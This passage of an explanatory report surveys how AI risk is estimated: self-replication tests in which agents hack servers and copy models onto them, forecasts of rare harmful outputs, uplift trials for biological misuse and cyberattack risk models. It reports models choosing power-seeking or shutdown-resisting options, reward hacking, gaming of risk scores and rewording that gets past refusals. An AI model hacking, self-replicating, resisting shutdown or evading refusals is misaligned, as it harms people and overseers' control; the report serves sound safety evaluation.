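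Real self-proliferation is probably more like the second row than the first. An agent that opens an account and then fails to rent a server still has the account, unless somebody notices and closes it. If so, DeepMind's result of zero successes supports a claim about only ten attempts, four of which the agent needs even if nothing goes wrong.

Even that claim holds only if the agent has no other route and cannot skip a milestone. Its chance of passing the next milestone must also be no higher than in the tests at every point in the campaign, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its mistakes breaks this last condition, as does one whose successes share a cause, like the good plan in the earlier example. This condition is the method's transport assumption, and the tests do not check it. Evaluators must also fix the number of tests in advance for the calculation to be valid,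 and they cannot use it to certify anything if even one test succeeds.

### What newer replication tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills needed for self-replication with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that includes passing identity checks and buying computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages of copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to those machines. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected.

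RepliBench scores each skill separately, so like DeepMind's milestones it doesn't measure success on the whole task. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) does. Researchers at the research group Palisade instructed agents to break into a server, copy a working AI model onto it and start the copy. The rates below exclude runs in which the model refused.

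| Model | Released | Completed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so they copied a Qwen model instead. Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The best Qwen model succeeded in 33% of runs. In a separate trial, it spread across three more machines in different countries in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction.

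We can infer little from these results about success against a defended target, because every server had one easy vulnerability and no defences. The researchers also supplied the machines, so the agents never had to obtain money or computing power. Since neither the models nor the tasks were DeepMind's, the results can't show whether its bound for Gemini 1.0 was right.

Agents can easily depart from a planned sequence. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones within each full run, so they didn't need prepared states. In one set of runs, 79% of agents logged in to the target with stolen credentials, but 94% gained full control of it, because its vulnerability allowed them to run commands without logging in. A milestone estimate that required the login would have missed those extra successes. Some agents also downloaded the model's weights, unprompted, from a public website instead of copying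 them from the first machine.

The GPT results also show that a bound from zero successes can quickly go out of date. With a uniform prior, GPT-5.1's 85 failures put its success rate below 4.2%. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in a third of its runs. The bound may well have been correct for GPT-5.1, but it gave no warning of GPT-5.4's success. The earlier milestones gave some warning, because all the models, including those that never completed a copy, often broke into the server.

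## Forecasting rare harmful outputs from small samples

Users may send a released model billions of queries, more than testing can cover. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour that never appears during development is likely to become prominent at this scale.

By the formula in the previous section, 1,000 queries without a harmful answer put the rate below 0.37%, which still allows up to 3.7 million harmful answers in a billion queries. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define *low-probability estimation* as estimating the chance that an input drawn from a given distribution makes the model produce an output with a specified property. Counting harmful answers in a small test can't distinguish a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. At a billion queries a day, the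 first would produce a harmful answer about every ten days, while the second would practically never produce one.

### Elicitation probabilities

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) get more information from each query by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. If evaluators instead sample one answer per query, a query with a probability of 0.001 and one with a probability of 0.000001 will probably both look harmless, even though the first is a thousand times more likely to produce the behaviour.

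Measuring this probability directly requires sampling many answers to the same query and counting the harmful ones, which takes a lot of compute. In most of their experiments, the researchers instead wrote one specific harmful answer and calculated the probability that the model would give exactly that answer. This takes a single pass through the model and doesn't require it to generate anything harmful. But it underestimates the probability of a harmful answer, because a model can express the same information in many ways.

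Elicitation probabilities lead to three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once.

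The aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is low. If each of 100,000 queries had a 0.00005 probability of eliciting a harmful output, the chance of getting at least one would be 99%.

### Extending a line from the ten riskiest queries

A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough idea of the elicitation probability that one query in 1,000 reaches, but contains no direct evidence about one query in a million. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest test queries with what they call the *Gumbel-tail method*:

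1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability gives a higher score, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score higher than each. For the tenth-highest score in 1,000 queries, the share is about 1%.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, to these ten points.
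4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score there back into a probability.

Suppose the top 1% of queries in a test reach a probability of 0.0001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.001. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces −ln p by a quarter of its current value.

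| Number of queries | −ln p | Score ψ | Highest expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 1.23 | −0.21 | 0.29 |

A test in which no query had more than about a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer would lead to a forecast that the riskiest of a billion queries has a 29% chance. The forecast is sensitive to the measured values. If the top 0.1% of queries had reached a 0.2% chance instead of 0.1%, the forecast would be 6% at 100,000 queries and 56% at a billion. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but all ten still come from one small sample.

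### Why the line might be straight

The method relies on *extreme value theory*, which studies the largest values in a sample. According to one of its main theorems, if the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. In the Gumbel family, one of the three, the share of draws above a given value eventually falls exponentially as the value rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line.

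The theorem doesn't determine which family fits elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family by analogy with training. As language models are trained with more compute, the logarithm of their average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The loss on a text is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that text. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is a little like training for longer. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but only data can show whether it works.

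Even in the Gumbel family, the line may be straight only over a short distance. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that the normal distribution belongs to this family although its tail is curved. One draw in 100 from a normal distribution lies at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 lies at least 3.09 above it. Extending a straight line through these points gives 4.6 for one in 100,000 and 7.7 for one in a billion, but the true values are 4.3 and 6.0. The forecast would be too high if elicitation scores behaved like this, and too low if their tail were heavier than exponential.

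The most dangerous errors come from a rare kind of query that the test misses. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including such a query, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance. In the example above, the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 0.02, but the actual worst case would probably be 0.5. Fitting a better curve to the ordinary queries wouldn't help, because they contain no information about the trick.

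### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics, all concerning dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They then measured elicitation probabilities for two Claude models and their base models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

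They compared the results with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. They also forecast how system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, would affect Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to multiple-choice questions. Each question had two options, one of which was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

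| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of these misses may not matter in practice, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny and no release decision depends on whether it is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹². The average absolute error was below 0.02.

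The direction of the errors matters more, since an underestimate gives developers false confidence. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Schwarzer and Niekum say the method tends to overestimate partly because of how it fits the line. On the logarithmic scale, the highest test score is on average rarer than the method assumes, so the extrapolated scores rise too fast.

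The forecasts' average error for worst-query risk fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries too, because the line needs to be only slightly longer on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice the longest distance they tested. In another experiment, which used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, the overestimates grew with the length of the extrapolation.

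The errors for misaligned choices are low partly because, on this measure, a forecast can't be wrong by much when the true probability is close to 1. For questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability of the misaligned option above 50%, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. A model that picks the misaligned option in a written question also might not act that way in practice.

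In the experiment closest to real misuse, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key term, however the model phrased it, although such an answer isn't necessarily one that somebody could use. They sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. The method's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would contain nothing worse than the test. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability exceeded 50% only at deployment, which are the cases where a warning would have been most useful.

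### Measuring the chance of any harmful answer

Repeated sampling costs too much to measure very small elicitation probabilities. In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, proposed *importance sampling* as a cheaper way. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that refuses less often, sample answers from this version, and correct for the alteration:

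estimated probability = (1/k) × the sum over k answers of h(x) × P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge model labels answer x harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the original's probability of giving that answer divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version with probability 0.2. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. If the fraction is 0.0005 for each of these, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001. Sampling 500 answers from the original would usually produce no harmful answers.

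Angell and colleagues tested this on five small open models with 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak (a trick to get around a model's safety training). Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct samples also show that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

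These figures depend heavily on the judge, because its mistakes also add up over 10,000 answers. If it wrongly labelled just one harmless answer in 50,000 as harmful, that error alone would produce Olmo's 18%. Angell and colleagues name judge error as a limitation. Judge error affects any attempt to measure very rare behaviour, because once the behaviour is rarer than the judge's false alarms, most of the answers it flags are false alarms.

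Their estimates could replace the single written answer that Jones and colleagues used in most of their tests, which would bring the forecasts closer to the risk that matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using another estimator in the same way. Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst-case risk of unseen queries, but they used only the spread of the test results, without fitting a tail. That approach can't predict a value above the highest test result, and their deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set.

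Importance sampling has two practical drawbacks. Changing a model's activations requires access to its weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. The method also relies on producing many harmful outputs, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn may be dangerous if the failures are severe. For such failures, extrapolating from milder evidence may be the only responsible option.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers, not access to the weights. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, much as the milestone method does for long tasks. For example, an evaluator could keep the tenth of prompts with the most extreme answers, generate variations that are at least as extreme, and keep the top tenth of those. Three rounds reach answers that only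 one prompt in 1,000 would produce. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers. But they assemble their prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Real users and attackers

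The Gumbel-tail forecast requires test queries from the same distribution as deployment queries, and it assumes that the model behaves the same way on both. Jones and colleagues met the first requirement by randomly splitting one pool of queries, but a developer has to find test queries that resemble future ones.

One source is past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour to predict its rate after release, and their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a form of reward hacking that occurred in 35.2 per 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7.

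Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, for example in how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Ordinary conversations therefore seem similar enough from one model to the next for past queries to be a useful guide.

This method counts misbehaviour directly, so it can't detect very rare kinds. The researchers put the detection limit at about 0.003%, or 30,000 cases in a billion replies. Past conversations could supply the test queries for a tail forecast of rates below that limit. But the sample leaves out business customers, software that uses the models directly, and anyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data, so it could easily miss a careful attacker.

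The forecast can also fail on real prompts even when the distributions match. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large.

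An offensive first word is much less serious than dangerous instructions, but this result is a warning because the errors are in the opposite direction to most of those in the Anthropic tests. This may be because a single model wrote all the queries in those tests from one set of instructions, so they may have been more alike than real users' prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum also analysed several ways to improve the forecast. Fitting more than ten points reduces noise but brings in less extreme queries, which may lie on a different part of the curve. A generalized Pareto distribution, a more flexible model of the tail, can fit heavier tails. A correction based on past errors removes only errors that recur predictably. None of these changes can reveal a kind of query missing from the test.

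They themselves propose training the model until its risk scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. They acknowledge that a model trained this way may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by producing the harmful content later in its reply.

Adaptive attackers violate the same-distribution requirement because they don't choose queries at random. They learn from each refusal, reuse whatever works and can share it with others. Even small changes in wording can help them. When Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 0.0015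 with the most effective rewording. Sending the original 1,000 times would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but sending the rewording 1,000 times would have a 78% chance of producing at least one. An attacker who finds such a wording can send it as often as they like, even if it would rarely appear among the random queries used for the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum simulated a simple shift of this kind in a game where users try to make a model reveal a password. When the test contained only the mildest family of attacks and deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions that are almost identical by standard measures can differ by any amount in their worst cases.

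Jones and colleagues did not study adaptive attackers. They suggest that developers could keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast as queries arrive. Changes in what users ask would then be less likely to make the forecast wrong, but the forecast would not account for a new kind of attack until someone had used it.

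## Estimating biological misuse risk from written tests and harmless laboratory work

A forecast of how often a model gives harmful answers doesn't show whether anyone could use them. For biological weapons, that depends on what a person can do in a laboratory. Evaluators estimate this with a series of safe substitutes, from written questions to harmless experiments.

What they want to know is the *uplift*, the improvement that AI gives someone over what they could do with other tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio:

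U = performance with AI / performance without AI

The people working without AI should still have the internet, since a real attacker would. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it doesn't show how often people succeed, so a rise from 1% to 5% gives the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that AI has created a new capability.

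### From questions to the laboratory bench

The table lists the main substitutes, with the assumption an evaluator has to make to get from each one to the next.

| Test | What it measures | Assumption needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether a model knows the facts and methods | A model that knows the facts can also work out why an experiment failed |
| Troubleshooting questions | Whether a model can diagnose a problem that an expert has described | It can also help a beginner plan a whole experiment |
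| Written protocols and computer-based tasks | Whether a person or model can produce a workable plan or design | A person can carry out the plan by hand |
| Harmless laboratory tasks | Whether beginners succeed at the bench | The same skills are enough for dangerous work, without a laboratory that someone else has equipped |

Models have done well on the first two kinds of test for some time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and another in chemistry. People with PhDs scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models overtook the biologists in early 2024 and scored up to about 61% by late 2025. On troubleshooting questions in biology, the best models scored almost 1.9 times the experts' 44%.

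The best-known troubleshooting test is the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models score 55% to 61%. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

But experts wrote these questions, so the questions already contain the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details to mention, or may not recognise a wrong answer. AISI has tried to address this with questions that combine a photograph with wording a novice would use. Models first outperformed experts on these questions in mid-2025.

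In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help novices with biology. They gave novices eight sets of tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four sets that experts had been tested on.

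The models often did even better when they worked alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score by themselves. Some of that difference is because the novices used older models, but a model's own score is clearly a poor estimate of how well a beginner will do with its help, even on tasks that involve no laboratory work. The study was also small for its range of tasks. Ten people answered all the question-based sets, and another 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each.

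Some newer tests have AI agents work without a human. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), agents use biological software and program laboratory robots. The researchers compared eight leading models with experts who worked for a total of 175 hours, and the agents matched or exceeded the experts. The researchers also checked one task in a real laboratory. If robots can do more of the physical work, an attacker's laboratory skill will matter less, but the attacker would still need access to the robots.

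### What five times the odds means

AISI asks models to write step-by-step protocols for laboratory procedures and has AI graders score them from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means something essential is missing. AISI then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024.

AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one, compared with a group that had only the internet. The interval was 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds and probability are different. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is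 odds of 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4. AISI's report doesn't give the two groups' success rates, and the same 4.7 could describe very different results:

| Success rate with the internet alone | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

So AI made the novices almost five times as likely to succeed only if very few of them would have succeeded without it. The result is still strong evidence of uplift in planning, because even the lower end of the interval is well above 1.

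### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to hands-on laboratory work. Earlier public trials of this kind were short or had ten participants or fewer. This one had 153, nearly all with very little laboratory experience. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

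The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and, in the last weeks, GPT-5. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

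The tasks stood in for *reverse genetics*, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence. The researchers kept the tasks biologically separate and used no dangerous pathogen. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

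| Outcome | Internet alone | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |

The researchers chose completion of the core sequence as their main measure before the trial. The p-value was 0.76, meaning that if the models made no difference, the group using them would do at least this well about 76% of the time. For growing cells, the p-value was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among those with good attendance. The group using models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

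Final success rates leave out partial progress, so the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. More people in the group with models than in the group without them completed each step, except the last step of assembling DNA.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. The model estimates a skill level for each participant and a separate effect of AI for each task. It pulls these effects towards their average, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on results from the others. The researchers estimated that AI would make success 1.42 times as likely on a new task of the same general kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

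The fitted statistical model estimates that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. The estimate for the core sequence is lower partly because the sequence includes assembling DNA, the one task on which the group with AI had a lower success rate than the group without it.

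### How both results can be right

AISI measured whether people could write a workable plan, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could carry one out. Suppose 20% of novices can write a workable plan with the internet alone and 54% can with AI, as in the middle row of the odds table. If one in ten of those with a plan can carry it out, success in the laboratory rises from 2% to 5.4%. In groups the size of those in the trial, that would mean one or two successes without AI and four with it, a difference the trial would usually fail to detect.

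The advantage may also shrink over eight weeks, because people in the trial's internet group could search for published methods, watch videos and try each task as often as they liked. The group with AI models requested their first materials sooner but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as the internet group. AI may have saved time on planning without helping people past the steps where most got stuck.

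AISI has also made the stronger claim that, in its internal studies, novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It published no success rates and no comparison group. Five of the nine people who completed the core sequence in Hong's trial had no AI, so success with AI doesn't show that AI was the cause. More motivated people may also use the model more and do better regardless of it. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded in growing cells.

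### What the trial can rule out

Hong and colleagues designed their study on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with AI models would complete the core sequence. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. The 27% prediction was far too high. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the sequence, so the true rate is probably between 2% and 13%.

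The trial provides much less information about the ratio between the groups. The observed ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 that the forecasters expected. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the observed ratio to 1.18. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

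When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing whether it can exclude an effect large enough to matter, such as a fivefold uplift. Hong's interval excludes a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

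These results apply to the people and conditions in the trial. Most participants were undergraduates, paid by the hour with a bonus for finishing the study. They had about 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker could spend years, recruit a trained partner or build better tools around the model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

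Other differences made the tasks easier than a real attempt. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Participants also didn't have to avoid attracting attention, as an attacker would. These differences make the absolute success rates too high, but the ratio could be too high or too low, because AI might help a lot or hardly at all with steps the study left out, such as obtaining equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

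### Missing skills or wrong advice

How long the result stays useful depends on why AI helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people get from practice and can't easily put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that biologists learn by apprenticeship, and that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to handle liquids properly. If the lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better answers from newer models will not help much.

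The trial offers some support for this. So few people could measure liquids accurately at first that the researchers lowered the entry requirement on the second day. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Between the second week and the last, the group with access to language models came to see them as less helpful, while the group without access increasingly believed that models would have helped.

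Growing cells was the easiest of the core tasks, although specialists had expected it to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. More than half the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA depends more on analysis that a computer can do, but the models often gave wrong answers about it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from the non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. It found frequent incorrect advice, including recommendations of the wrong materials and the wrong method, and reports that 2026 models give more accurate advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection.

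Both explanations probably apply, but to different tasks. For assembling DNA, the evidence for the wrong-advice explanation is fairly strong, so a trial with current models could find a larger effect, though the evidence doesn't show how much larger. Checking the accuracy of a 2026 model's advice wouldn't settle this, because that is another written test, and the 2025 trial showed that good results on written tests may not carry over to laboratory work.

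### How developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold

Company thresholds refer to uplift only loosely. Vaccaro and colleagues quote Anthropic's commitment to identify whether a model can "significantly help" people deploy such weapons, and OpenAI's to track whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Neither phrase specifies an amount of uplift, and the companies measure it with different tasks, scoring and comparison groups.

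Developers have relied mostly on written evidence and added precautions when they could no longer rule out the danger. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards in 2025, partly because novices with AI did notably better in the company's trials of planning how to acquire a weapon. They add that previous uplift studies typically had only eight to ten participants. OpenAI and Google also increased their precautions that year. OpenAI and Anthropic have since included tasks from ABC-Bench in their model cards, the documents that describe a model's test results.

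Under this approach, a strong result on written tests is enough to justify safeguards as a precaution, even if the developer doesn't know how much the model helps with laboratory work. This is because leaving out necessary safeguards would be much worse than adding unnecessary ones. To move a model back below the threshold, the developer would need evidence that it doesn't help, and Hong's trial can't provide that for a model released in 2026.

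Written trials have also tested people with more expertise. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a 2026 trial in which biologists with PhDs planned a catastrophic biological scenario. They averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, an uplift of about 1.7, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Whether the AI's help counts as significant depends on how close the plans came to working and whether an expert could repair the remaining faults, neither of which the uplift ratio measures.

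Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) instead compares the company's model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an openly available Chinese model. A small number of novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, some using a pre-launch version of Beam and others using Kimi K3. Reflection scored the plans on 14 features that a successful protocol should have. Fewer plans from the Beam group scored above zero, and the group's top score was lower.

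Reflection asked what Beam's release would add to the danger, given that anyone can already use Kimi K3. That is a reasonable question for a single release, but the answer can't show whether the danger from both models is acceptable. If every developer compares its model with the strongest one already available, each release can look harmless while the help available to an attacker keeps growing. Reflection says that its trial had no laboratory component and that it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

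Such trials take months, and by the time Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, developers had already released stronger models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to shorten the wait with a measurement model that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Each fitted weight β gives the change in uplift per additional point on that benchmark. Developers would then run a human trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift exceeded a set limit. Fitting the weights requires trials of several model generations on comparable tasks. For laboratory work, there is one large trial, and its participants could switch freely between models. It therefore provides a single value of U, with a wide interval, and cannot show how uplift changes as benchmark scores rise.

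The risk might also rise by less than the measured uplift. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

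## From benchmark score to the probability of a cyberattack

A fivefold uplift need not mean five times the risk, because harm also depends on how many people try, how often they try, and how much damage they do when they succeed. AI can change each of these by a different amount. Quantitative risk models therefore estimate them separately, first without AI and then with it, and multiply:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × P(success) × damage per successful attack

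Most attacks have several stages that must all succeed, so an attack's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage, as in DeepMind's milestone method.

The link to AI is the difficult part, because an evaluator may know a model's score on a hacking benchmark but has no record of how criminals with that model fare compared with criminals without it. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have tried to make up for the missing data with *expert elicitation*, which means collecting estimates from specialists by a fixed procedure.

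### What experts read into a Cybench score

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, spreads through the network, and steals data or money. They asked about only one stage of this attack, namely how likely the group is to develop and deploy working malware if the phishing works. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had put this probability at 25% without AI.

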